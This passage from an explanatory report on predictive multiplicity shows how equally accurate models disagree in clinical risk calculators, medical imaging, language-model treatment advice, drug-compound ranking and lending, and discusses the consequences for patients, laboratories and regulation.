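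All five models classified the same 66.5% of the test patients correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly. They disagreed about the remaining 22%. Where they agreed, they were wrong about roughly one patient in seven.

Some of the gap between the estimates may be easy to remove. One model tended to give risks near 0 or 1 and another gave more intermediate ones, so recalibrating both might bring them closer. Performance within hospitals was also weaker than the high overall AUC suggests. Death rates ranged from 7% to 61% across hospitals, so a model can score well partly by distinguishing one hospital's patients from another's. At the two hospitals with the highest death rates, models trained on local data had AUCs of only 0.67 to 0.73. Performance also differed between types of patient. Two of the models did better than the rest among anaemic patients, which would be a reason to prefer them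 for such a patient.

### Two official calculators for heart disease

Doctors in the United States decide whether to recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, partly by a patient's estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. From 2013 they used the Pooled Cohort Equations to estimate this risk. A 2026 guideline recommends a newer calculator, PREVENT. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) applied both calculators to 6,098 people whom researchers had followed for about ten years. The C-statistic, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time, was 0.730 for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 0.727 for PREVENT.

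Under the new guideline, 506 people lost a recommendation for statins and 215 gained one, together about 12% of the group. But the guideline also lowered the threshold from 7.5% to 5%, so switching calculators doesn't fully explain these changes. The effect would have been much larger with the old threshold. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* estimated that, at that threshold, PREVENT would reduce the number of eligible patients by 78.2% in a group of 36,430 who were not taking statins.

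Calibration gives a reason to choose PREVENT over the old calculator. Murphy and colleagues found that the number of heart attacks and strokes was 50% to 64% of what the old calculator predicted, depending on the risk category, and 81% to 115% of what PREVENT predicted. The comparison may overstate PREVENT's advantage, because its developers had used data from the same people.

A doctor helping a patient decide whether to start a statin also needs a model that estimates the patient's risk without one. But many people in the records used to build such calculators were taking statins. According to *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, PREVENT underestimated the risk of people who were not on statins, and the older calculator, PCE, came closer to their actual risk. The model that is better calibrated for the whole population may therefore be worse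 for this decision.

Anyone who chooses PREVENT must also choose among its several versions. The full version, which Murphy and colleagues used, includes a urine test, a measure of blood sugar and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. The basic version leaves these out and had a C-statistic of 0.722. At the same 5% threshold, 50.4% of people qualified for statins under the full version and 54.0% under the basic version, a net difference of about 220 people.

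English data show wider disagreement among more models. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) applied 19 methods to the records of 3.6 million patients, and the resulting models had C-statistics of about 0.87. Patients whose risk was near 10% according to QRISK3, the calculator English doctors commonly use, had risks of 2.4% to 7.2% according to a neural network. Of the 223,815 patients whom QRISK3 put above 7.5%, another model would have put 57.8% below that threshold. Some of this disagreement was due to error, because several models treated patients who had left the study early as if they had stayed healthy and so underestimated the risk. A hospital could reject those models for that reason.

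Calculators can also disagree because they predict different things. *Interpretation of CVD risk predictions in clinical practice* (Lagerweij, Moons and colleagues, 2019) applied four widely used calculators to 18,137 Dutch adults. Using each calculator's own threshold, the share of people who would get preventive drugs ranged from 0.2% to about 14%. One calculator predicted only deaths, while another counted a broad range of heart and circulatory disease. A patient's treatment therefore depends on which calculator the doctor uses, although this isn't predictive multiplicity in the strict sense.

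### Whether more accurate models conflict less

Black and colleagues argued that the more complex models that improve accuracy can also conflict more. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tested this on medical images. It trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of image, including chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds, with 50 networks for each combination of image type and network design. Those 50 differed only in the starting weights of their last layer.

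The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. The researchers then compared a network design with 5.3 million adjustable weights to one with 19.5 million.

| Image type | Accuracy, smaller design | Accuracy, larger design | Change in share of images with full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |
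| Retinal scan | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
| Chest X-ray | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |

Conflict fell clearly where accuracy rose clearly, and otherwise hardly changed. More complex models therefore don't always conflict more, but Black and colleagues claimed only that they can. Suppose two models are each wrong about 15 of 100 patients and share 10 of those errors, so they disagree on 10 patients. A more complex pair might each be wrong about only 11. They would disagree on six patients if they shared eight errors, but on 16 if they shared three. Whether conflict rises or falls depends on whether the extra complexity mainly removes errors or mainly makes the models err on different patients.

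Black and colleagues relied partly on comparisons between simple linear models and neural networks, whereas the imaging study compared two very large designs. The imaging study also left out conflict caused by different training images. Its results support improving accuracy to reduce conflict among large image models, but a hospital replacing a simple risk score with a neural network should measure the effect for itself.

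Even an improvement affects patients unevenly. Switching to the larger design barely changed average accuracy, but it created or removed a conflict for about 5% of the chest X-rays. Some patients who had a stable, correct diagnosis under the smaller design had a disputed one under the larger design.

It can also be hard to tell which networks are equally good. On the breast ultrasounds, the accuracy of networks with the same design differed by up to 16 percentage points, yet the study's main test couldn't distinguish them because there were only 156 test images. That test is conservative, and a second test, which compares two networks image by image, distinguished many more. For one design on abdominal CT scans, it distinguished all but 12% of the other networks from the best.

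The researchers also let groups of networks answer only when all members agreed. On abdominal CT scans, two single networks agreed on 93% to 96% of images, depending on the design. When a group of ten gave an answer, a second group of ten gave the same answer 96% to 98% of the time. On breast ultrasounds, the figure fell for two of the four designs, apparently because the second group often abstained. On chest X-rays, the groups still agreed on some wrong diagnoses.

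### How stable one patient's classification is

A hospital with only one model can check how easily a different sample of past patients would have changed a decision. Riley and colleagues propose the classification instability index for this. Developers rebuild the model on at least 200 resampled versions of the original data, as in the heart attack example described earlier, and apply each rebuilt model to every original patient. For each patient,

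instability index = share of rebuilt models that put the patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model.

Suppose the original model gives the woman a 7% risk, and 130 of 200 rebuilt models put her at 10% or more. Her index is 0.65. The conflict ratio is 0.35, because it measures the share of rebuilt models in the minority, regardless of which side the original model is on. An index above 0.5 is a warning that most of the rebuilt models disagree with the hospital's own model.

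In their heart attack example with a 10% threshold, when the model was built from 40,830 patients, the index was small for everyone except people with risks very close to 10%. When the model was built from only 500 patients, some people whose original estimate was 20% had an index of 0.15 to 0.20. But a low index doesn't rule out conflict with models of another kind, so patient 195's index might not have been unusual.

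In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) advise developers to report the spread of plausible estimates along with the single best one. Averaging over that spread can change the best estimate. In one of their examples, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the rebuilt models is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. The average is the better guide because the expected gain from a biopsy is linear in the risk. At a 5% threshold the gain is 20*p* − 1, which is +0.02 at a risk of 5.1% and −0.06 at 4.7%, so he would gain or lose little either way.

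If 60% of the plausible estimates are below the threshold and 40% are above it, the doctor may want more information before acting. Riley and colleagues add that uncertainty can be greater for some groups, citing a model for cancer patients starting chemotherapy whose predictions were less certain for Black patients than for others.

### Language models that give different advice

Patients and doctors now also ask general-purpose language models what to do. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models in spring 2025 on four hospital decisions without a single right answer, asking each model about each decision five times. The models disagreed on all four. In one case, a woman had just been treated for a bleeding ulcer, and three models recommended restarting her blood thinner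 before she went home while three did not. Some models also gave a different answer in two of the five runs.

A later study used newer models and real patients. In *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 identical summaries of 67 patients with an unruptured aneurysm, a bulge in a brain artery that could burst. Their recommendations on whether to treat matched those of the hospital's specialist team in 50, 49 and 48 cases respectively, so the models were about equally accurate by this measure. But their recommendations differed for 13 patients. Claude differed from the other two in eight of these cases, and in seven of those it recommended observation while the others recommended treatment.

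Each model gave the same answer all five times for more than 80% of the patients, so asking one model again is a poor way to find disputed cases. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) also found that most of the 12 models it tested nearly always repeated their decisions. The physicians in that study were typically about as divided as a 72 to 28 vote, and a model's answers didn't vary more on the cases that divided the physicians most.

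The wording of a case can also change a model's recommendation. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended treating aneurysms more often than specialists did when the case was written in the third person. When the researchers rewrote the case in the patient's own voice, Gemini's tendency disappeared but ChatGPT's remained. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also found that superficial changes to a case affected recommendations, although most models did about as well as clinicians on the original versions.

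Language models also disagree on when to decide, ask for more information or defer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave three models these options on the same incomplete cases. Depending on the pair, two models chose differently in 33.5% to 61.5% of them.

In ten of the aneurysm cases, all three models recommended treatment but the specialists chose observation. Narayan and colleagues found that in all ten, the specialists knew something relevant that was missing from the summary, such as a patient's dementia or serious heart disease. A doctor who consults a language model should therefore try more than one and also ask what the summary leaves out.

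### What to do for a disputed patient

**Another test** is often the best option. With a harmless and perfectly reliable test, the hospital would treat only patients who have the disease, for an expected gain of 9*p*. If the woman's risk is 7%, that is 0.63, compared with 0 for leaving her untreated. If it is 13%, the gain is 1.17, compared with 0.3 for treating her straight away. The test is therefore worth at least 0.63, about twice as much as knowing which model to follow. Real tests are worth less because they are sometimes wrong, cost money and can harm patients.

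A scan can measure the calcium in the heart's arteries. Among people with a PREVENT risk between 3% and 5%, Murphy and colleagues found that 2.4% of those with no calcium had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, compared with 8.4% of those with a calcium score of 100 or more. These rates are on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, so the scan could resolve many disagreements between the calculators.

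But if doctors use a calculator to decide who gets the scan, the choice of calculator matters again. In a Brazilian study, *PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral*, the two calculators were about equally good at detecting calcium. Yet PREVENT put 51.4% of the people with a calcium score of 100 or more below a 5% risk, compared with 25.9% for the older calculator. A hospital could keep the choice of calculator from determining who gets a scan by offering one to anyone on whom the calculators disagree.

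**Specialist review** helps most when the specialists have information that the models lack, as the aneurysm team did. It doesn't guarantee a single answer. A scoring system that aneurysm experts developed gave a clear recommendation for 40 of the 67 patients, and recommended treatment for 21 of them. The hospital's team chose treatment for 13 of the same 40.

**Watchful waiting** suits diseases that develop slowly and show signs when they get worse. The aneurysm team chose observation for 49 of the 67 patients. Narayan and colleagues put the yearly risk of rupture at about 0.5% to 1%, which for many small aneurysms may be no greater than the risk of the procedure. The doctor should set a date for the next scan and say what finding would lead to treatment. Waiting would be dangerous for someone with a suspected clot, and an ultrasound can check for one the same day.

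**The patient's preference** can settle a disagreement between models by moving the threshold. If the woman would want a referral at a 5% risk because she fears a missed cancer, or only at 20% because she wants to avoid surgery, both models lead to the same decision. Riley and colleagues describe an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5% with a plausible range of 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the upper end of the range and ask for another test.

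These options can be combined, but the doctor should usually consider a further test first, because it may resolve the disagreement and the patient's preference will be better informed afterwards. If no test is available and the estimates are close to the threshold on either side, the expected loss from either choice is small, and the decision should normally follow the patient's preference.

### What to tell the patient

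Riley and colleagues don't recommend telling every patient how uncertain their risk estimate is, because a single risk is already hard to understand and more numbers may cause anxiety without changing anything. But the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know. One member's family had been told that a patient had a "70% chance of survival". The member later wondered how reliable that figure was and thought that knowing might have changed the treatment.

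A reasonable rule is to tell patients that models disagree when the disagreement could change what they choose. If every good model puts a patient well above the threshold, the doctor can give one estimate and answer questions. If the models point to different treatments, a patient who hears only one estimate doesn't know there is a choice to make. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* raises a concern about consent, and this seems to be the strongest part of it.

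In roughly half of US states, consent law requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Most other states require them to disclose what a reasonable doctor would. A reasonable patient would probably want to know about a conflict between models that could change the treatment. Under the doctor-based standard, though, a doctor may have little duty to mention the conflict as long as few other doctors do.

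The doctor could tell the woman with the ovarian tumour:

> Of 100 women with results like yours, one method estimates that about 7 have cancer, and another estimates about 13. The two methods have equally good records. We normally refer women to a cancer surgeon when the estimate reaches 10 in 100, so the methods disagree about whether to refer you. We can do another scan first, or refer you now if you would rather not wait.

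The medical record should include the same details as the record of any other disputed decision, such as the model versions and both estimates. It should also include the threshold, the options the doctor offered and the patient's preference. If the hospital didn't check whether the models disagreed, the record shouldn't suggest that it did.

### Who answers for the decision

Landon and colleagues advise clinicians who use language models to "retain final accountability for bedside decisions". That is fair for what a doctor can see and change, but a doctor who sees only the 7% estimate can't know that another model gives 13%. The hospital chose the model and decided what to display, so it should answer for those choices and for whether anyone checked for disagreement between models. The developer should answer for how it tested the model and what it told the hospital.

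US medical device law doesn't expressly address conflicts between models. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals isn't a medical device. To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and professionals must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A simple heart-risk calculator may meet these conditions, but a network that reads X-rays can't. The doctor treating the woman with the tumour could review which facts produced the 7% estimate and still not learn that another model gives 13%.

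The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that does count as a device. Developers of most moderate-risk devices must show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, meaning about as safe and effective for the same use. Two models could meet that standard and still give opposite results for many patients.

A developer that replaces its model generally needs a new FDA clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, so that the developer can make them without a new application. Neither route expressly requires the developer to count the patients whose results would change. A hospital can ask for that count before it installs an update, or run both versions on data from its own recent patients.

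## Selecting compounds for testing

In the earlier example, a drug company could test only 500 of the 20,000 molecules in its library, and two equally accurate models ranked the same compound 450th and 900th. A laboratory can test the compound to find out which model was right, which a doctor or a lender often can't do. But it can't test all 20,000 molecules, and it rarely learns anything about the ones it leaves out.

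### How a structure becomes a place in a ranking

Chemists first turn each molecule into numbers. A fingerprint is a long row of yes-or-no entries recording which small groups of atoms the molecule contains. A graph neural network starts from the atoms and bonds. It repeatedly passes information between neighbouring parts of the molecule, combines the results into one description of the whole, and uses this to calculate the probability that the molecule is active. Co-folding models predict the three-dimensional shape that a protein and a molecule form together.

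An active compound is useless as a drug if it never reaches the bloodstream or poisons the patient. Companies therefore also use models of absorption and toxicity, which are trained on other data. Each of these models can reject good compounds. If three models each reject 10% of the good compounds and their errors are unrelated, the company loses about 27% of them before testing anything.

The budget alone then sets the cut-off at 500 compounds, whereas a hospital's 10% threshold reflects a judgement about harms. With money for 1,000 tests, the company would test the disputed compound under either model. If it instead added 100 higher-ranked molecules to the library, the compound ranked 450th would fall to 550th and miss the cut-off, although nothing about it had changed.

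Because only the top of the list gets tested, the AUC can be a poor measure of a model's value. Chemists often use the enrichment factor, which is the proportion of compounds at the top of the list that are active, divided by the proportion in the whole library. *Budget-Constrained Compound Library Prioritization with Risk Awareness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports both measures for compounds aimed at BACE, an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. On compounds whose core structures were new to the model, the AUC was 0.76, and the top 1% held about twice as many active compounds as a random selection of the same size. Another model with the same AUC could do much better or worse in that top 1%. A company with 500 tests should choose its set of competing models by how many active compounds each places in the top 500.

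### The search that found halicin

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, looked for molecules that stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They tested 2,335 drugs and natural products, found 120 that worked, and trained a graph neural network on the results. The network had an AUC of 0.896. They then used it on three compound libraries in turn, retraining it with the new results before each next library.

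| Library | Molecules in the library | Tested | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Repurposing Hub, highest scores | 6,111 | 99 | 51 |
| Drug Repurposing Hub, lowest scores | (same library) | 63 | 2 |
| Anti-tuberculosis library, highest scores | 9,997 | 200 | 0 |
| Anti-tuberculosis library, lowest scores | (same library) | 100 | 0 |
| Part of the ZINC15 database | 107,349,233 | 23 | 8 |

The failure in the anti-tuberculosis library was no surprise, since the highest score there was only about 0.37, compared with 0.97 in the Drug Repurposing Hub. ZINC15 had too many high-scoring molecules, with 3,260 above 0.8. The researchers narrowed these to 23 by also requiring a structure unlike any known antibiotic and testing only molecules they could obtain. The eight successes were each active against at least one of five species of bacteria.

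Stokes and colleagues also had to choose among the 51 active molecules from the first library. They favoured those that were still in development, had low predicted toxicity and differed from the training molecules. One compound met all three criteria, a possible diabetes treatment that they renamed halicin. It later cured mice of infections that resisted standard antibiotics.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues cite this search as a case where conflicting predictions could change which compounds a laboratory tests. Halicin ranked 89th in the model that Stokes and colleagues used, so it was among the 99 compounds they tested. They also ranked the library with five other models. Halicin ranked 61st in one, a version of the same network without some added chemical features, and between 273rd and 1,987th in the other four. A laboratory that tested the top 99 compounds from any of those four would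 have missed it.

Stokes and colleagues take this as evidence for their kind of network, but it is weaker than it seems because they compared the models on a compound they had found with one of them and already knew to be a success. Another model might have ranked a different good antibiotic highly, but nobody tested its top 99 compounds. The ranks also don't show whether the six models were equally accurate overall, so this may not be predictive multiplicity in the strict sense.

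Other searches have followed the same pattern. In 2023, a group that included Stokes found abaucin, which acts mainly against one species of hospital bacterium, by training a neural network on about 7,500 tested molecules. The review *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* describes several more candidates. Software has also begun to do more of the selection. *MoLRSI* (2026) compares the hit rates of 107 compounds selected by an AI agent and 241 selected by experts. Because the agent and the experts picked different compounds, this comparison evaluates their whole selection procedures. To evaluate predictions alone, the study also compared two models on 271 compounds that an earlier project had tested, of which only 21 were active.

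Test sets in this work often contain few active compounds, which makes it hard to tell models apart. If a test set contains 22 active compounds and a model finds 70% of them, the standard error of that figure is about ten percentage points. A company that sets its tolerance by this uncertainty will have to accept many models as equally good.

### Where the harm of a bad choice falls

A compound can't be wronged, so a bad choice harms others, and much of that harm comes later. A compound that the model wrongly favours wastes money, chemists' time and perhaps laboratory animals. If every later check misses its toxicity, the compound can injure volunteers in a clinical trial. The model may also wrongly reject a drug that future patients needed.

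When a model wrongly predicts that a compound is active, the first laboratory test usually reveals the error. But a compound wrongly predicted to be inactive is not tested, so the error goes undetected, and patients who might have taken the drug never learn that it was possible. The company's records then contain results mostly for compounds that its models predicted to be active, much as a lender's records contain repayments only from the people it accepted.

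Such searches rarely test low-scoring molecules, but Stokes and colleagues tested 63 of them, and two, about 3%, were active. If 4,000 molecules in that library remained untested and 3% of those were active too, the search would have missed about 120 active molecules, more than twice the 51 it found. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two active molecules out of 63. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 11%, or between 16 and 440 missed molecules. Many of them might have been weak, toxic or similar to existing antibiotics, but halicin was also only one of the 51 active molecules that the search found.

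### How far equally good models disagree about molecules

Few published studies both show that models are equally good and measure how much they disagree about molecules. The closest is *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026), in which Qiu, Xu and Wang trained a network three times, with different random seeds, on 337,570 pairs of molecules and proteins to predict which pairs interact. The three models performed almost equally well, with an average precision (how well a model ranks pairs that interact above pairs that don't) between 0.908 and 0.922.

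They then had each model pick ten molecules out of 468 for each of 469 proteins. On average, two models shared only 2.2 of their ten picks. Unrelated lists would share about 0.2, so the models had clearly learned something in common, but changing the seed would still change about eight of the ten molecules a laboratory tested for each protein.

The different picks seem to have been about equally successful. Laboratory measurements already existed for 70 of the molecules and 65 kinases, a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs block, and no seed led to clearly more active molecules than another. The hit rate would therefore give the company no reason to prefer one seed, although the seed would determine which molecules it found. The comparison used only one network design and three seeds, so the figure of 2.2 may not hold elsewhere.

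Models can disagree more when they differ in more than their seeds. Qiu and colleagues also compared 13 published systems on 711 drug structures and 614 human proteins. In 77.8% of comparisons, two systems that each picked ten molecules for the same protein had none in common. But the systems weren't equally good. When each picked five molecules per kinase, the co-folding model Nesso-1 found an average of 2.9 active ones and UniDTI found 0.9, while random picks would have found 0.6. A laboratory working on kinases has a reason to prefer Nesso-1 to UniDTI. Nesso-1 was the only co-folding model in the comparison, so we can't tell from these results how far two equally good co-folding models would disagree.

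*PairIT* (2026) presents a system for designing molecules. It also reports how often two other models, a random forest and a neural network called MiniMol, gave a molecule the same yes-or-no label.

| Predicted property | Agreement on existing test molecules | Agreement on newly designed molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the enzyme BACE | 83.5% | 63.0% |
| Passes from the blood into the brain | 84.9% | 64.7% |
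| Acts against HIV | 69.7% | 51.9% |
| Blocks hERG, which can disturb the heart's rhythm | 87.6% | 71.8% |

Agreement was lower for new designs on every property. For HIV it was close to the 50% that two coin tosses would give. The two models may not have been equally accurate, so some of the disagreement may be due to one being worse. The drop still matters for drug discovery because companies want new molecules. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes a similar problem with older methods, which often fail on structurally new compounds, the kind that antibiotic research needs most.

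Agreement can also be misleading. Some of the 13 systems picked nearly the same molecules whatever the protein. Ten molecules filled 85% of the places on BALM's lists, for example. Two systems that both favour such molecules will agree often, but their agreement is weak evidence about the protein in question. To check for this, Qiu and colleagues took the kinases that a system had picked for one drug and counted how many of them a different drug blocked. BALM's picks included about 1.3 active kinases out of five for either drug, while Nesso-1's included 2.4 for the intended drug and only 0.9 for the other.

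Broadly active molecules can be useful in a first search for any activity, but they are less useful to a company that wants a drug to block one kinase and spare the others. In a test of whether the systems could match pairs of drugs to the right kinases, Nesso-1 got all the comparisons right in 71% of cases and BALM in 0.2%. The purpose of the search should therefore determine how we judge whether models are equally good.

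Combining all the systems by averaging their ranks found about 2.0 active molecules per kinase, fewer than Nesso-1 found alone. Ensembles help most when their members are similarly good, and here the weaker systems diluted the best one's rankings.

### Two models and 200 tests

Suppose a laboratory can afford 200 tests and has two models, A and B, for ranking compounds. Testing the top 200 from either model would find 40 active compounds. The two lists share 80 compounds, 28 of them active. Each list has another 120 compounds, 12 of them active. Before testing, the laboratory knows that the models have performed equally well in the past, but not how many compounds in each group are active.

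It could choose a model and test that model's whole list. Or it could test the 80 shared compounds, and draw 60 at random from each of the two remainders:

| Compounds | Tested | Active, on average |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 80 | 28 |
| Only on A's list | 60 | 6 |
| Only on B's list | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 40 |

On average, splitting the tests finds as many active compounds as following one model. It also shows which model did better on the compounds they disagreed about, which testing only A's list cannot do. If 6 of the 60 compounds tested from A's remainder are active, the laboratory can estimate that about 12 of all 120 compounds in that remainder are active, and that A's full list would have yielded about 40. This estimate depends on drawing the 60 at random. Testing the 60 with the highest predictions might find more active compounds, but the laboratory could no longer use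 the result to estimate how good the whole list was.

Sixty tests per model can reveal only large differences. Suppose nine of model A's compounds are active and three of model B's. If compounds from both models had the same 10% chance of being active, a gap of six or more would still occur about one time in ten. The laboratory should keep the results and add to them in later projects before it gives up on model B.

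When one model is better, splitting the tests finds fewer active compounds than following that model. If A's remainder holds 18 active compounds and B's holds six, following A finds 46, following B finds 34, and splitting finds 40. A laboratory that can test in two batches can do better than an even split. It first tests the 80 shared compounds and 30 from each remainder, which finds 34 active compounds on average. It then uses the last 60 tests on the remainder that has yielded more active compounds. If that is A's, the total rises to 43. If it is B's, which would happen by chance less than one time in ten, the total is 37.

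### Choosing tests by disagreement

Active learning extends this idea over many batches:

1. Train several models on the results so far.
2. Choose a batch of compounds, partly because the models disagree about them.
3. Test the batch.
4. Add the results to the training data and start again.

A compound on which all the models agree may be a good candidate, but its result will probably change the models very little. A test of a disputed compound shows that some of the models were wrong about it, and retraining then corrects them for similar compounds too. Laboratories usually want active compounds as well as information, so a common rule gives each compound the score

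priority = average prediction + *k* × spread,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the models' predictions and *k* sets how much the laboratory will pay for information. Suppose ten models all give compound X a 30% chance of being active. For compound Y, five of the models say 10% and five say 40%, so the average is 25% and the spread is 15 points. With *k* = 0, the laboratory tests X first. With *k* = 1, Y scores 40% against X's 30% and goes first. The laboratory gives up five points of expected success to learn which five models to trust about compounds like Y.

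That trade makes sense only if the laboratory will use what it learns, so *k* should normally be zero in the last batch of a project. Disagreement also isn't worth pursuing if it comes from noisy measurements, because the models may still disagree however many compounds the laboratory tests.

Testing the compounds a model is most certain about works badly, because most molecules are inactive and so most of the confident predictions are of inactivity. When Qiu and colleagues used Nesso-1 to keep the quarter of molecules whose predicted chance of activity was closest to 0 or 1, they kept only about 2% of the active molecules, compared with 79% when they kept the quarter with the highest predicted activity. Selecting by certainty is more sensible for a lender deciding which cases to automate.

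Active learning doesn't remove the influence of the first model. Qiu and colleagues point out that in laboratories where software chooses each round of experiments, different selections lead to different data for the next round. Two companies that start with the same data and different seeds could therefore end up with different models as well as different compounds. Disputed compounds just below the cut-off are a good place to look for missed drugs. Testing a few random low-ranked compounds can catch a serious failure but not much more. If 1% of the discarded compounds are active, 20 random tests will find none of them about four times out of five.

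### A rule written for conflicting predictions

Regulators already have a procedure for conflicts between models in one part of drug development, the assessment of impurities. Making a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it, and some of these can damage DNA and cause cancer. The ICH M7 guideline sets out how companies should assess and control these impurities. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry, adopted it in 2014 and last revised it in 2023.

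If nobody has tested an impurity adequately, the company uses two computer programs that predict the result of the Ames test, a laboratory test for mutations in bacteria. The guideline requires the programs to complement each other, so one applies expert-written rules about dangerous chemical structures and the other finds statistical patterns in past test results.

- **Both predict no mutations:** the company can treat the substance as an ordinary impurity, without an Ames test.
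- **Either predicts mutations:** the company either limits the impurity to a very low level, normally 1.5 micrograms a day for a drug that people take for life, or runs the Ames test. A negative test overrides the prediction.
- **The predictions conflict or are inconclusive:** an expert can review them and give reasons for accepting or rejecting either one.

Requiring two different kinds of program makes it less likely that both will miss the same danger. Suppose each misses 20% of mutagenic impurities. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 4%, but if they make the same errors, the second program adds nothing. Using two programs also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 15% of harmless impurities and these errors are unrelated too, at least one of them flags about 28%. This is acceptable because a false alarm usually leads to a laboratory test or tighter control,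 while a missed mutagen could give patients cancer.

*Principles and procedures for implementation of ICH M7 recommended (Q)SAR analyses* (Amberg, Beilke and colleagues, 2016) describes what an expert review should contain. In practice, a prediction that a molecule causes mutations stands unless the reviewer can refute it. The reviewer considers whether the suspicious part of the molecule could react with DNA, or whether something else in the structure prevents it. Ames results for closely related molecules are especially useful. The ICH M7 guideline itself allows a company to treat an impurity as non-mutagenic if the drug contains the same suspicious structure and has tested negative. The reviewer also checks whether a program was built with data on similar molecules, because otherwise it may have no basis for a prediction. The company should record the evidence and the reasoning so that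 a regulator can check them.

This procedure provides much of what a justification needs. It settles in advance how to handle a conflict, puts the burden of proof on the less cautious answer, and brings in evidence that the programs may have lacked. One weakness is that the guideline specifies the kinds of program but not the products, so a company could run six programs and submit results from only the two that found nothing. Naming the two programs before looking at any impurity would prevent this.

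### The FDA's guidance on credible models

No comparable rule governs which compounds a company tests for activity. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) explicitly excludes drug discovery. It covers models whose output supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft therefore doesn't apply when the company uses a toxicity model to choose its 500 compounds, but it does apply if the company later submits predictions from the same model to justify doing fewer animal studies.

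The draft defines credibility as trust, based on evidence, in how a model performs in a particular "context of use". A company establishes that trust in seven steps. It defines the question, defines the model's exact role in answering it, and assesses the risk of relying on the model. It then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from it, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. The amount of evidence should match the risk.

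The plan has to describe how the company developed and evaluated the model, so it would be a natural place to report competing models. Suppose a toxicity model predicts that a compound is safe for the liver, but four of ten equally accurate models disagree. The chosen model's overall accuracy would be a poor reason to skip a liver study in animals. The company could report the conflict and run the study, or show that the four models performed worse on similar compounds.

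The guidance would not be binding even in final form, and it was still a draft in 2026. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as "still pending finalization". The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* also includes ten guiding principles, developed with the European Medicines Agency and published in January 2026. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left, which made the pace of the agency's plans uncertain. In November, the FDA (2026), which now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order, still described a regulatory framework for it as a key priority.

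A company can't always tell during discovery which predictions it will later want to submit, so it should keep the model versions, the rankings and the results of competing models from the start, including those for compounds it decided not to test. If a discarded compound later turns out to work, the company can also use these records to see which models would have found it.

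## Deciding on a loan

When models disagree about a compound, a laboratory can test it. A lender can find out whether an applicant would have repaid only by lending the money. Suppose a loan earns the lender $600 if the borrower repays it and costs the lender $5,400 if the borrower defaults. For an applicant whose risk of default is *p*,

expected profit = 600(1 − *p*) − 5,400*p* = 600 − 6,000*p*.

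The lender breaks even at a risk of 10%, so it refuses anyone above that. Two equally accurate models put an applicant's risk at 8% and 12%. On average, lending to her earns $120 if 8% is the better estimate and loses $120 if 12% is.

The lender therefore has little at stake in her case. If it thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be the better one, her average risk is 10% and it can expect the same profit whether it lends or not. For the applicant, the choice of model determines whether she gets the loan, which might pay for the car she needs to get to work. But approval also carries a risk for her, because 8 or 12 in 100 borrowers like her, depending on which estimate is right, will default and damage their credit records.

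The lender could also pay for more information. Suppose an officer could learn which estimate is better by checking the applicant's pay slips. The lender would then lend only if her risk was 8%, so it would earn $120 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $60 on average. A check that costs less than $60 pays for itself. A more expensive check mainly benefits the applicant, and the lender would have to accept the cost above $60 to treat her fairly. Real checks are worth less than $60 because they don't always show which estimate is better.

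The lender could also charge her more. At a risk of 12%, it breaks even if a repaid loan earns about $736. She would get the loan, but if her risk is really 8%, she would pay $136 extra because of the lender's choice of model. Higher payments may also make her more likely to default.

On 1,000 loans to people like her, the lender gains $120,000 if about 80 borrowers default and loses $120,000 if about 120 do. A difference that large is easy to detect, but only if the lender has made the loans.

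### How much models disagree about borrowers

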